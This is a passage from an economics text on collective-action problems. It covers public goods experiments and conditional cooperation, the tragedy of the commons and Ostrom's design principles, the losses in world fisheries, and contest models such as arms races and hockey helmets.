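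A small share of the benefit and the chance to shirk unseen both encourage free riding, but a group can have one without the other. If 200 villagers can all see who turns up to mend the dam, nobody can shirk unseen, though each gets only a small share of the benefit. When four strangers put sealed envelopes into a pot, each has a large share, but nobody can see what the others gave.

Each person's share shrinks as the group grows only if people divide the good between them. A lighthouse is as useful to each ship when a hundred ships pass as when four do, so the return to each shipowner stays the same and the total benefit grows with the group. Brennan and Brooks think this case is more realistic, and that the temptation to free ride therefore doesn't depend on group size. The claim that larger groups do worse can thus mean either that they do worse when the multiplier is fixed and the return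 falls, or when the return is fixed and the multiplier rises.

For people who care only about their own money, a falling return changes how much they should give only when it drops below 1. With a multiplier of 5, each of four players gets back 1.25 tokens for every token given and should give everything. With six players the return is 0.83, and each should give nothing. Further growth makes no difference, because they should already be giving nothing. Being noticed matters to such people only if somebody can later reward or punish them. In a group already facing a dilemma, then, Olson's first effect occurs only if members care about more than their own money, and his second only if they will meet again or mind what others think.

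### What people contribute

Ledyard describes a simple public goods experiment. Four students each receive $5 and put as much of it as they like into an envelope. The experimenter adds up the contributions, doubles them and divides the result equally among the four. If the students cared only about money and made no mistakes, they would give nothing. Together they typically give between $8 and $12 of the possible $20.

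Contributions usually fall when people play repeatedly. In 1984 Isaac, Walker and Thomas had groups of four and ten play for ten rounds. Each dollar contributed returned either 30 or 75 cents to every member, including the giver, so giving it cost 70 or 25 cents. On average people gave 51 per cent of their tokens in the first round and 37 per cent in the last. With the lower return, contributions fell from 43 to 17 per cent, but with the higher return they fell only from 60 to 57. People therefore responded to the price of giving, although purely selfish players would have given nothing at either price. In two other early experiments with low returns, contributions fell from 50 to 9 per cent and from 68 to 8 per cent.

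Such a decline has at least two possible explanations. People may be generous at first to encourage others, and stop when there is little time left to benefit. Or they may need a few rounds to work out that keeping their tokens pays better. James Andreoni tried to separate these explanations in 1988. He used groups of five in which everyone had 50 tokens a round and the return was 0.5. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds. In other sessions, Andreoni shuffled twenty people into new groups after every round, much as Nash had proposed to Flood and Dresher.

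People in the fixed groups gave less in every round than people in the shuffled groups, which is the opposite of what we would expect if early generosity were an investment in the group. The average contribution fell from 24.1 tokens to 5.8 in the fixed groups and from 25.4 to 12.2 in the shuffled groups. Ledyard warns that people who keep meeting new partners may simply be slower to learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. The result was also unusual. In pooled data from 27 studies, with 711 groups, people who stayed together gave more than people who didn't. Learning can't fully explain the decline, because contributions recovered when Andreoni restarted the game, and people who had learned to keep their tokens would have had no reason to start giving again.

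### Conditional cooperators

A group can average 50 per cent because everyone gives half, or because half the people give everything and the rest give nothing. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a way to tell what each person was doing. They recruited 44 students in Zurich, none of them economists, for a single round of the four-player game described above, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Every student first had to answer ten questions about the rules correctly.

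Each student then chose an ordinary contribution and filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens. A die roll selected one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. For example, if those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the selected member's table listed 5 for that average, the selected member gave 5. Any entry might cost real money, so the students had a reason to answer truthfully. They played only once, so they could not be building a reputation.

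Half of the 44 students were "conditional cooperators", who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of them matched the others' average exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and only about 12 per cent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the average. Thirteen students, or 30 per cent, wrote zero in every row. Six gave more as the others' contributions rose to about 10 tokens, then gave less as those contributions rose further. Of the last three, one always gave a single token and two showed no clear pattern.

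Ordinary altruism doesn't explain conditional cooperation. In this game, contributing a token costs the giver 0.6 and brings the others 1.2, regardless of how much the others contribute. An altruist would therefore give everything if they valued a token for someone else at more than half a token for themselves, and nothing if they valued it at less. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that theories of altruism, or of the pleasure people get from giving, imply that a person's contribution doesn't depend on other people's. Conditional cooperators seem to care about fairness, reciprocity, or something else that depends on what others do.

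Their behaviour may also explain why contributions fall. Suppose three players give exactly what the others gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth never gives. If the three begin with 10 tokens each, the average for each of them to match is (10 + 10 + 0)/3, so they each give about 6.7 in round two. Their contributions shrink by a third each round, to about a quarter of a token each by round ten. Even without a free rider, contributions fall from 10 tokens to just under 4 by round ten if all four players give 90 per cent of the others' previous average. Fischbacher and colleagues concluded that stable contributions were very unlikely among anonymous players, even if most of them were willing to cooperate.

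Later studies broadly confirm the division into types. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2009 study by Herrmann and Thöni that found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia but a different mix of other types. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave regardless of what others did. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the shares as 61.3 per cent conditional cooperators and 19.2 per cent free riders.

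That 2026 paper reports similar shares in its own data on 2,938 people, with 58.4 per cent conditional cooperators and 14.0 per cent free riders. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper sorts people by how much they gave in the first round. Anyone who gave between 10 and 90 per cent counts as a conditional cooperator, including people who would have given half whatever the others did. The other 27.6 per cent count as full cooperators because they gave nearly everything in that round, but many may have done so because they expected others to do the same. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2025), a survey of the experiments since Ledyard's, finds that contributions tend to follow people's beliefs about what others will give.

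### How much is confusion

Some contributions are probably mistakes. If a selfish player's best choice is to give nothing, every mistake looks like generosity, because nobody can give less. Saijo and Yamaguchi tested this in 1992 by running the game with a return of 0.7 and also with a return of about 1.43, at which giving everything is best for both the player and the group. With a rough summary of the payoffs, people gave about 35 per cent of their tokens in the first case and only about 50 per cent in the second. Neither greed nor kindness explains the second result, because giving less than everything in that case costs the player and everyone else money. With a detailed table of payoffs, the averages moved to about 18 and 72 per cent, much closer to what selfish players would give.

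Andreoni got a similar result in 1993 with a game in which a selfish player would give 3 of 7 tokens and the group did best if each player gave 6. Players could therefore mistakenly give either more or less than the selfish amount. They gave 2.84 tokens on average.

Some conditional cooperators may not be trying to be fair. Ferraro and Vossler in 2010, and Burton-Chellew and colleagues in 2016, had people play against computers, so nobody else gained from what they gave. About half still appeared to be conditional cooperators. They may have been copying the computers because they weren't sure what to do, or treating the game as one where success depends on matching. The Zurich students answered questions about the rules correctly, but that evidently doesn't rule out these explanations.

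But some people do seem to understand the game and match on purpose. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) varied the financial incentives and found that about a quarter of their participants were "strong" conditional cooperators, who matched others' contributions only when doing so increased the group's total. Someone who was merely copying would have no reason to check this. The share of people who cooperate conditionally out of fairness is therefore probably well below the 50 to 60 per cent that the tables suggest, but it isn't negligible. Ledyard, writing before anyone had used such tables, guessed that about half of all players act much as game theorists predict, 40 per cent respond to incentives but also make mistakes and care about fairness, and 10 per cent behave inexplicably, though he called these conjectures "outrageous".

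### Groups of sixty and a hundred

Few laboratories can seat a hundred people, so for a long time there was little good evidence about Olson's claim. Around 1990, Isaac, Walker and Williams ran groups of 40 and 100, mostly paying students in course credit and letting each round last several days. With a return of 0.3, the large groups gave more than groups of four and ten. In a group of a hundred, however, a return of 0.3 means every dollar given produces $30 in total. When they lowered the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributions were much smaller. In the only such group that played for cash in one sitting, contributions reached zero by the tenth round.

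Weimann and colleagues made room for their participants by linking laboratories in four German cities. Participants had €1.20 to divide in each of ten rounds and stayed in the same group throughout. After each round they learned the group's average contribution but not who had given what. Eight groups played each version of the game. The table also includes the multiplier, which is the group size times the return.

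| Group size | Return | Multiplier | Given in round 1 | Given in round 10 | Average, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Weimann and colleagues concluded that Olson was wrong, since large groups contributed substantial amounts even though each person got back only 2 or 4 cents per euro contributed. Their results refute the claim that such groups will provide almost nothing, at least in the early rounds. With the return fixed, increasing the group from 60 to 100 people slightly raised the average contribution, from 11.1 to 13.4 per cent at the lower return and from 20.2 to 22.8 per cent at the higher one.

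Yet the same figures support Olson if the multiplier is fixed instead. Groups of 8 with a return of 0.25 and groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 both double whatever their members give. The groups of 8 gave 26.9 per cent of their money and the groups of 100 gave 13.4 per cent, a statistically significant difference. When a larger group means that each member gets a smaller share of the same total return, people do fall further short of what they could achieve.

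To explain the whole pattern, Weimann and colleagues proposed that people cooperate more when the shared gain is easier to see. They measured the gain by subtracting 1/*n* from the return, which gives the average amount each member gains when somebody contributes one euro. It is 12.5 cents in the groups of 8, 3 cents in the groups of 100 with the higher return, and a third of a cent in the groups of 60 with the lower one. Because they thought of this explanation after seeing the first results, they tested it with eight more versions, and the new results were consistent with it. In total, 5,160 people took part.

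The experiments provide little evidence about Olson's other effect, because nobody could identify a free rider in any of the groups. People in a real neighbourhood or profession often can, which may give small groups an advantage that these figures don't measure.

### What universal defection predicts, and for whom

The prediction that everyone will give nothing is poor for the first round of these games, in which people commonly give between a quarter and a half of what they have. It is much better for the last round when the return on giving is low, but it can still fail badly when the return is high, as in the groups studied by Isaac, Walker and Thomas that still gave 57 per cent in round ten. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), an experiment with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, finds that some groups settled into lasting cooperation and others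 into lasting free riding. Letting players pay to punish each other can also change the course of the game, but *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), with 7,100 participants, finds that whether the group gains overall depends on the rules.

Conditional cooperators prefer to give when others give and to keep when others keep. Once their payoffs include this preference, they have no dominant strategy, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. If all four players want to match each other exactly, everyone giving 20 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone giving nothing or the same amount in between. Their problem is to settle on the best equilibrium, as in the stag hunt, which a later section covers.

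Even one committed free rider can end cooperation among players who match each other's contributions. If three players each give the average of what the others give and the fourth always gives nothing, the only equilibrium is for everybody to give nothing, because if any of the three gave something, the one giving the most would be giving more than the average of the others. The same is true if all four always give a little less than the average of the others. In both cases the group gives as little as four selfish players would, although most or all of its members were willing to cooperate.

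Whether that outcome goes against everyone's goals depends on why people match. All four would earn more if everybody gave, 32 tokens each instead of 20. They would also all earn more if the three matchers gave everything and the free rider gave nothing, because the matchers would get 24 each and the free rider 44. The matchers give up those 4 extra tokens rather than be taken advantage of. If they mind unfairness that much, the outcome with one free rider is not an improvement for them. Full cooperation probably would be, but the tables that people fill in don't establish how they rank the outcomes.

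## Overuse of shared resources

Economists call something a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep people out and each person's use leaves less for the rest. Fish stocks, groundwater and forests are examples. So is a pasture, which differs from a pure public good because grass that one cow has eaten is gone for every other cow. The problem is that people take too much, rather than giving too little as free riders do. This overuse is usually called the tragedy of the commons.

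### How many animals the herders keep

Suppose each animal on a pasture earns its owner a profit of 120 minus the total number of animals there. With 20 animals, each earns 100, but with 100 animals, each earns only 20 because each gets less grass. The total profit is highest with 60 animals, which earn 60 each, or 3,600 together. With 59 or 61 animals, the total would be 3,599.

Suppose five herders share the pasture and agree to keep 12 animals each, so that each herder earns 720. If one of them, Marta, adds a thirteenth, every animal earns 59 instead of 60. Marta's herd then earns 13 × 59 = 767, which is 47 more than before, and the other four herders lose 12 each. The new animal reduces the earnings of the animals already there by 60, but Marta's own herd bears only 12 of that, and she ignores the 48 that the others lose.

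An extra animal pays its owner as long as it earns more than it takes from the rest of the owner's herd. If the other herders keep *Y* animals between them, the best herd for Marta is half of 120 − *Y*. That makes 36 animals if the other four keep 48, and 20 if they keep 80. Five herders with 20 animals each are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, and the game has no other. For *n* herders with equal herds of *x* animals, the same rule requires *x* to be half of 120 − (*n* − 1)*x*, which gives *x* = 120/(*n* + 1). (The formula treats animals as divisible.)

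| Herders | Animals each | Animals in total | Earnings per animal | Total earnings | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 100% |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 89% |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 56% |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 1,100 | 31% |
| 59 | 2 | 118 | 2 | 236 | 7% |

The last column equals 4*n*/(*n* + 1)². The share falls as *n* grows because a herder who owns one *n*th of the animals bears only one *n*th of the damage. A single owner bears all the damage and keeps the right number of animals, while eleven herders each take account of only an eleventh of it and together keep almost twice that number.

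All of them lose by it. Eleven herders earn 100 each at the equilibrium and would earn about 327 each from equal shares of the best total. The equilibrium is deficient for any number of herders above one, although nobody has a dominant strategy, since the best herd depends on what the others keep. If two herders could choose only between 30 animals and 40, they would be in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each would earn 1,800 if both kept 30 and 1,600 if both kept 40, while a herder who kept 40 against the other's 30 would earn 2,000 and leave the other with 1,500. (The herders do jointly maximise something, though not their total earnings, as a later section explains.)

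### Lloyd, Gordon and Hardin

William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist, described the problem in 1833 in *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population*. He asked why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" and the common itself so bare. A farmer who puts too many animals in a private field takes the grass from his own herd, but on a common he takes most of it from other people's. Lloyd was mainly interested in wages, and he argued that parents with many children add workers to a labour market they share with everyone else, but bear only part of the resulting fall in pay.

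The economic analysis of the problem came from fishing. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation at sea reflects the fact that the sea's resources yield no economic rent, which is what a resource earns beyond the cost of the labour and equipment used to exploit it. The sole owner of a fishing ground would limit the number of boats to keep the rent high. Where anyone may fish, new boats arrive until a boat earns no more than it costs to run, and no rent is left. The same happens on the pasture as the number of herders grows very large. The total approaches 120 animals, and the animals earn almost nothing. Copeland and Taylor, in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, credit Gordon with the first complete analysis of open access and the biologist Garrett Hardin with making the problem famous.

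In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the loss of −1 from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of it. He therefore keeps adding animals. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and each is caught in a system that "compels him to increase his herd without limit".

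The words "without limit" are a mistake. Hardin's +1 and his fraction of −1 stay the same however crowded the pasture gets, but another animal is worth less on a crowded pasture. In the model, Marta stops at 20 animals if the other four herders keep 80 between them, and the total never passes 120, however many herders there are. Hardin's figures also imply almost no loss to the group, since each added animal brings its owner nearly 1 and does 1 of damage in total. Overuse is serious only if the total damage is well above the owner's gain.

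A shared resource can still collapse. In the model, the grass grows back every season, but fish stocks may recover slowly or not at all. If fish are cheap enough to catch, boats can keep making money until few fish are left. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed. Whether open access destroys a resource or leaves it crowded and unprofitable depends on costs and biology, which the herdsman's reasoning leaves out.

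Hardin's main subject was human population. He opened with the nuclear arms race, which two scientists had described as a dilemma with "no technical solution", then argued that population growth was the same kind of problem. He proposed giving up the idea that every family may decide how many children to have, and accepting "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The pasture example supports this argument only if each extra child burdens other people more than it benefits them, parents escape much of the burden (Hardin blamed the welfare state for that), and births stay high unless somebody restricts them.

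Hardin's premise about births has held up poorly. The United Nations estimates that women had about five children on average in the late 1960s and have a little over two now. Most countries reached the lower rate without coercion, though China is a large exception. His arithmetic about the pasture is still sound because it doesn't depend on that premise.

### Open access and common property

The most important criticism of Hardin is that most historical commons had members and rules, and the pasture in his essay had neither. Like Lloyd's, it was closer to a field that nobody owned. In English villages, the right to graze animals on the common belonged to particular households. Local courts fined people who put out too many animals or put them out in the wrong season. Many villages allowed each household only as many animals as its own land could feed through the winter.

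Under open access, nobody has the right to keep anyone else out, whereas under common property a definite group has that right and can also limit what its own members take. Economists had encouraged confusion between the two by calling both "common property". Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop objected to this in 1975, in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*. They wrote that the economic literature of the previous twenty years came down to the maxim that everybody's property is nobody's property, as if any resource with more than one legal user must become a free-for-all. They pointed out that institutions based on common property had helped people manage natural resources since prehistory.

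The pasture model shows why both powers matter. Keeping strangers out limits the number of herders, which prevents the nearly complete waste that Gordon described. But five herders with exclusive rights to the pasture still lose 44 per cent of what it could earn, and even two lose 11 per cent. They also need a rule, such as 12 animals each, and some way to respond if Marta adds a thirteenth.

Hardin's position was less extreme than the pasture example suggests. The essay lists several ways to ration entry to the crowded national parks of the United States: selling the parks, auctioning the right to enter, admitting people on merit, holding a lottery and making people queue. Hardin's definition of coercion also included taxes and parking charges. Hardin later said that the essay should have been called "The Tragedy of the Unregulated Commons". Karpoff (2021) nevertheless thinks the essay is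 conceptually flawed, because Hardin traced the problem to free choice in a world of limits and so looked to coercive regulation, whereas Gordon and other earlier economists had looked to property rights. Neither Hardin nor these economists paid much attention to the possibility that users might make and enforce their own rules.

### Commons that lasted

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, collected examples of users doing this in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, people wrote down the rules for their shared land in 1483. A 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the mountain pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of every fine.

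Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared irrigation water for centuries, and in many places they take turns. The next farmer in line has good reason to make sure the one before stops on time, so the watching takes almost no extra effort. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey, who used to fight over the best spots, worked out another rotation in the 1970s. They made a list of the spots and drew lots for them every September, and each boat moved one place along the coast every day. Everybody got a turn at the good spots, and anyone whose turn it was would notice an intruder.

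Ostrom also studied failures. In two other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, rival groups of fishers never managed to agree on rules, and too many boats chased the fish. Comparing cases like these, Ostrom listed eight features that long-lasting systems tended to have, and called them design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
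3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow for repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users organise themselves.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own organisation.

Under such rules, the payoffs in the table no longer apply, because fines change what an extra animal is worth to a herder. But someone has to enforce the rules, and enforcement is itself a public good. A herder who reports Marta takes on all the unpleasantness and gets only a share of the benefit. The successful groups Ostrom studied had often found ways to avoid this problem. Valencia's farmers watched one another while they waited for their own water, and Törbel paid its official out of the fines.

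Twenty years later, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás tested the principles against 91 studies of commons around the world in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). The evidence supported the principles well. The researchers' main change was to split three of them in two, for example by separating the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource. However, the studies were not a random sample of commons, and they used different criteria for success. Existing trust among villagers may also make it easier both to write good rules and to look after a forest. The review is therefore better evidence that the principles are associated with success than that adopting them could save a failing group's resource.

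### Talk without enforcement

In a village, people talk, watch one another and impose fines all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these matters most. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner separated them in the laboratory. Eight students received tokens to invest in each round. A token in a safe investment paid 5 cents. A token in the common pool paid 23 cents, minus a quarter of a cent for every token in the pool.

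This game has the same structure as the pasture example. The group earns the most above the safe return when it puts a total of 36 tokens in the pool. At equilibrium, each of the eight students puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group gets 32/81, or about 40 per cent, of the maximum gain. The formula 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² gives the same share for eight herders.

When students had 25 tokens each and could not talk, they kept only about 21 per cent, so they overused the pool even more than the theory predicts. Some groups then had one chance to talk before returning to private choices, and they kept about 55 per cent. Groups that could talk before every round kept about 73 per cent. The students learned the group's total but not how much each person had put in, and nobody could enforce a promise.

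In theory, such non-binding talk should have changed nothing. Players who care only about money would break their promises in the last round, so they would have no reason to keep them in earlier rounds. Part of the improvement may have come from students explaining the payoffs to one another, since a group that starts below the equilibrium can gain just by making fewer mistakes. But that can explain a rise only to about 40 per cent. For the groups to reach 73 per cent, most students must have kept to an agreement that they could have earned more by breaking.

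Fines alone worked less well. When students could pay to fine one another but could not talk, they took somewhat less from the pool, though the fines and the cost of imposing them used up the gain. The groups that did best talked first and then chose their own system of fines.

### The high seas and the atmosphere

People with a more pessimistic view reply that the resources people worry about most lack the features that made some groups succeed. Eight students in a room can discuss a plan and meet again in the next round, and the villagers of Törbel could see one another's cows.

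A coastal state controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shore. Beyond that, on the high seas, ships from any country may fish, so Ostrom's first condition fails. Penalties are also weak, because generally only the country where a ship is registered can punish it, and an owner who dislikes that country's rules can register the ship elsewhere. Regional organisations set catch limits, but governments can decline to join, and members can often opt out of particular limits.

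The atmosphere is even harder to protect, because nobody can keep a country from releasing carbon dioxide into it and no authority can fine a government that releases too much. The countries that have emitted least are often among those that will suffer most, and many of the people who will bear the damage are not yet born and can't help make the rules. Some of the conditions do hold. Governments record how much fuel their countries burn, so monitoring is fairly good. They have also met every year but one since 1995 to discuss the problem, but global emissions are higher now than when the meetings began.

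Ostrom accepted much of this. *Revisiting the Commons*, which she wrote with four colleagues in 1999, adds that a treaty binds only the governments that consent to it, and that people have only one planet, so they can't learn from their failures and start again on another. Global cooperation can still succeed, though. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It helped that few companies made these chemicals, that substitutes turned out to be affordable, and that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

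The reply also explains less about fishing than it seems to, because boats catch most of the world's marine fish inside the 200-mile zones, where governments have the right to exclude people and punish offenders. Manuel Barange, who directs the fisheries division of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), told the environmental news site Mongabay that illegal fishing is a problem but "the biggest problem is insufficient management of fisheries".

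### How much the world's fisheries lose

The FAO assesses the world's fish stocks every two years. It counts a stock as overfished if the stock is smaller than the size that would support the largest catch fishers could repeat year after year. In the June 2026 assessment, 37.6 per cent of stocks were overfished and 62.4 per cent were sustainable, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The sustainable share was 64.5 per cent two years earlier, but *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026), published by the seafood certifier MSC, attributes part of the fall to the FAO's method. The new assessment covers 2,665 stocks, compared with about 500 in earlier ones, mainly because the FAO now counts separately many stocks that it used to group together.

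Counting stocks treats small and large ones equally. Mongabay also reports that, measured by weight, 72.6 per cent of the assessed landings in 2023 came from sustainable stocks, because governments manage large and valuable stocks such as tuna better than small ones. The world's total catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes since the late 1980s and was about 92 million in 2024, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026).

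Fishers have had to work much harder for that catch. The World Bank's *The Sunken Billions Revisited* (2017) estimates that fishing effort, which combines the number of boats and people with the power of their equipment, grew at least fourfold in the four decades to 2012, while the marine catch did not even double. The average fisher landed just under 5 tonnes a year in 1970 and 2.3 tonnes in 2012, despite far better boats and equipment. The World Bank also compared the state of marine fisheries in 2012 with the most profitable state that they could sustain:

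| | In 2012 | Most profitable state |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of commercial fish in the sea | 215 million tonnes | 579 million tonnes |
| Annual catch | 79.7 million tonnes | 89.7 million tonnes |
| Fishing effort (2012 = 100) | 100 | 56 |
| Revenue | $100.4 billion | $140.6 billion |
| Costs | $97.4 billion | $54.3 billion |
| Net benefit | $3.0 billion | $86.3 billion |

By these figures, the world gave up $83.3 billion in a single year. Lower costs would account for 52 per cent of the gain, better prices for 33 per cent and a bigger catch for only 15 per cent. Prices would improve because a recovered sea would hold larger fish and more of the valuable species. A count of overfished stocks therefore leaves out much of the loss. The FAO does not class a stock as overfished if it is large enough to support the biggest possible catch, even if twice as many boats as necessary fish it.

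Fisheries in 2012 kept about 3.5 per cent of the net benefit they could have had, which is roughly what the pasture model gives for 113 herders and close to Gordon's prediction that open access leaves no rent. Open access is probably not the only cause, because the $3.0 billion they kept includes subsidies, which encourage fishing that would not otherwise pay. The total is also rough, because the World Bank treated all the world's marine fisheries as one. Its 95 per cent range of $49.7 to $104.9 billion allows for errors in the data but not in the model. Even the bottom of that range is many times what the fisheries earned.

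### Whether the fishers themselves lose

Every herder on the pasture would earn more if they all cut their herds equally to reach a total of 60 animals. Other ways of reaching 60 can leave some of them worse off. If one of the eleven herders became the sole owner, total earnings would more than triple to the maximum of 3,600, but the other ten would have to leave and would each lose the 100 they earned before.

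Fisheries reform would require fishing effort to fall by 44 per cent, and the World Bank expects boat owners and fishers who have to leave the industry to bear most of the cost. Many fishers are poor and have little other work available. If everyone stayed and fished for a little over half as many days, the cost would be shared more evenly, but boats and crews would be idle for much of the year and some of the savings would be lost.

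Compensation could in principle leave everyone better off. The industry's yearly costs would fall by $43 billion, and crews' pay is only part of that, so the gain of $83 billion would cover all the lost pay of those who left, even if none of them ever found other work. In the World Bank's model, if fishing effort fell by 5 per cent a year for ten years, net benefits would be slightly below their current path for the first two years and well above it afterwards. Over the long run, at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the fisheries would be worth $1.2 trillion instead of $514 billion.

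Overfishing leaves fishers worse off as a group. Reform with compensation could make each of them better off, so the present state goes against all their goals. But fishers who expect to lose their boats under a reform without compensation have good reason to prefer continued overfishing.

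## Competition for position and products people adopt because others have

Fishing fleets can waste money even when nobody overfishes. Regulators limited the total catch of halibut off Alaska but let any boat compete for it. The boats raced to the fish, and by the early 1990s the season in the main fishing areas had shrunk to two or three days a year. A faster boat brought its owner more halibut and left that much less for everyone else. Economists call it a contest when people spend money or effort to win a prize and the spending mainly affects who gets it.

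### Ten rivals for one prize

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model in 1980. Each rival spends as much as they like, nobody gets their money back, and each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. It works like a raffle in which anyone can buy any number of $1 tickets.

Suppose ten equal rivals compete for $100. If the other nine spend *Y* dollars between them, a rival who spends *x* dollars has an expected net gain of 100*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. Spending one more dollar raises the expected winnings by about 100*Y*/(*x* + *Y*)², so it is worthwhile as long as this increase is more than $1. The best amount to spend is therefore the *x* at which (*x* + *Y*)² = 100*Y*. If all ten spend the same amount, *Y* is 9*x*, so 100*x*² = 900*x* and each rival spends $9.

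The rivals thus spend $90 between them to win $100. Each pays $9 for a one-in-ten chance, worth $10, and so gains $1 on average. Drawing lots would give each the same chance for nothing. If they agreed to spend only $1 each, each would gain $9 on average. But a rival who broke that agreement and spent $21 would have a 70 per cent chance of winning and would gain $49 on average.

With *n* rivals, each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*²:

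| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Average gain from the contest | Average gain from drawing lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 | $50 |
| 5 | $16 | $80 | $4 | $20 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 | $10 |
| 100 | $0.99 | $99 | $0.01 | $1 |

As with the lawsuit in an earlier section, the competition leaves every rival worse off on average only before the winner is known. Afterwards, one of the ten is $91 better off and glad to have competed.

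A stronger rival may prefer competing to an equal lottery. Suppose two rivals compete for $100, and each dollar the stronger one spends counts as much as three from the weaker. Each then spends $18.75. The stronger rival wins three times out of four and gains $56.25 on average, which beats the $50 from an equal lottery. Both would do better with a lottery that gave the stronger rival a 75 per cent chance, because each would save $18.75. But rivals who disagree about which of them is stronger may not find a lottery that both accept.

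### When the spending produces something useful

Firms that race for a patent make discoveries along the way, and students who compete for university places learn things. Whether this makes the contest less wasteful depends on who benefits. Suppose every dollar the ten rivals spend also produces 40 cents of useful output. If outsiders receive it, the rivals still spend $90 and the outsiders gain $36, so the overall loss is $54. The rivals are as badly off as before, but the outsiders would lose their $36 if the contest ended.

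If the 40 cents goes to the rival who spent the dollar, the waste doesn't shrink. Each dollar then costs that rival only 60 cents, so the rivals compete harder. Each spends $15, gets $6 back and loses $9, as before.

A contest can also help find the best contestant. A hospital could save its applicants a lot of effort by choosing surgeons at random, but its patients would suffer. The $90 is pure waste only if nobody except the rivals cares who wins.

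### Arms races

Two hostile states are in a contest if each mainly wants to be stronger than the other. If both have ten battleships and both build ten more, the balance between them is unchanged, but each has paid for ten ships. Neither could safely have stayed at ten while the other built, because it would have faced a fleet twice the size of its own.

In 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in a ratio of roughly 5 to 5 to 3, and scrapped many of those they had. Each accepted a smaller fleet in return for smaller rival fleets, which suggests that they cared more about relative strength than about the ships themselves. But Japan resented its lower share and announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

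Weapons also have uses outside the race, such as deterring other countries, so not all the spending is waste. An arms race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each state would want to arm even against a disarmed rival. If both arm only out of fear, mutual disarmament is also an equilibrium, but neither can be sure the other will disarm.

### Hockey helmets

In 1969 a blow from a stick fractured the skull of Ted Green, a professional ice hockey player with the Boston Bruins. Most players still went without helmets. The economist Thomas Schelling's 1973 essay *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with a player's explanation from *Newsweek*. He thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but went without one because the other players did. He added that if the league had required helmets, everyone would have worn them and nobody would have minded.

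One explanation is that a player without a helmet sees and hears slightly better. The advantage cancels out when nobody wears one, and they all still risk a fractured skull. If so, the players are in a contest, and going without a helmet may be the dominant strategy. Another possibility is that a player in a helmet looks timid if nobody else wears one and ordinary if most players do. Then no player would want to be the only one to change, whether all of them wore helmets or none did.

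The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens without a rule. About 70 per cent of players already wore helmets when the National Hockey League made them compulsory in 1979, with an exception for established players. That would be surprising if going bareheaded had been each player's best choice whatever the others did. The fear of looking timid fits the figure better, though many younger players had worn helmets in junior leagues and may have been used to them.

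### Long working hours

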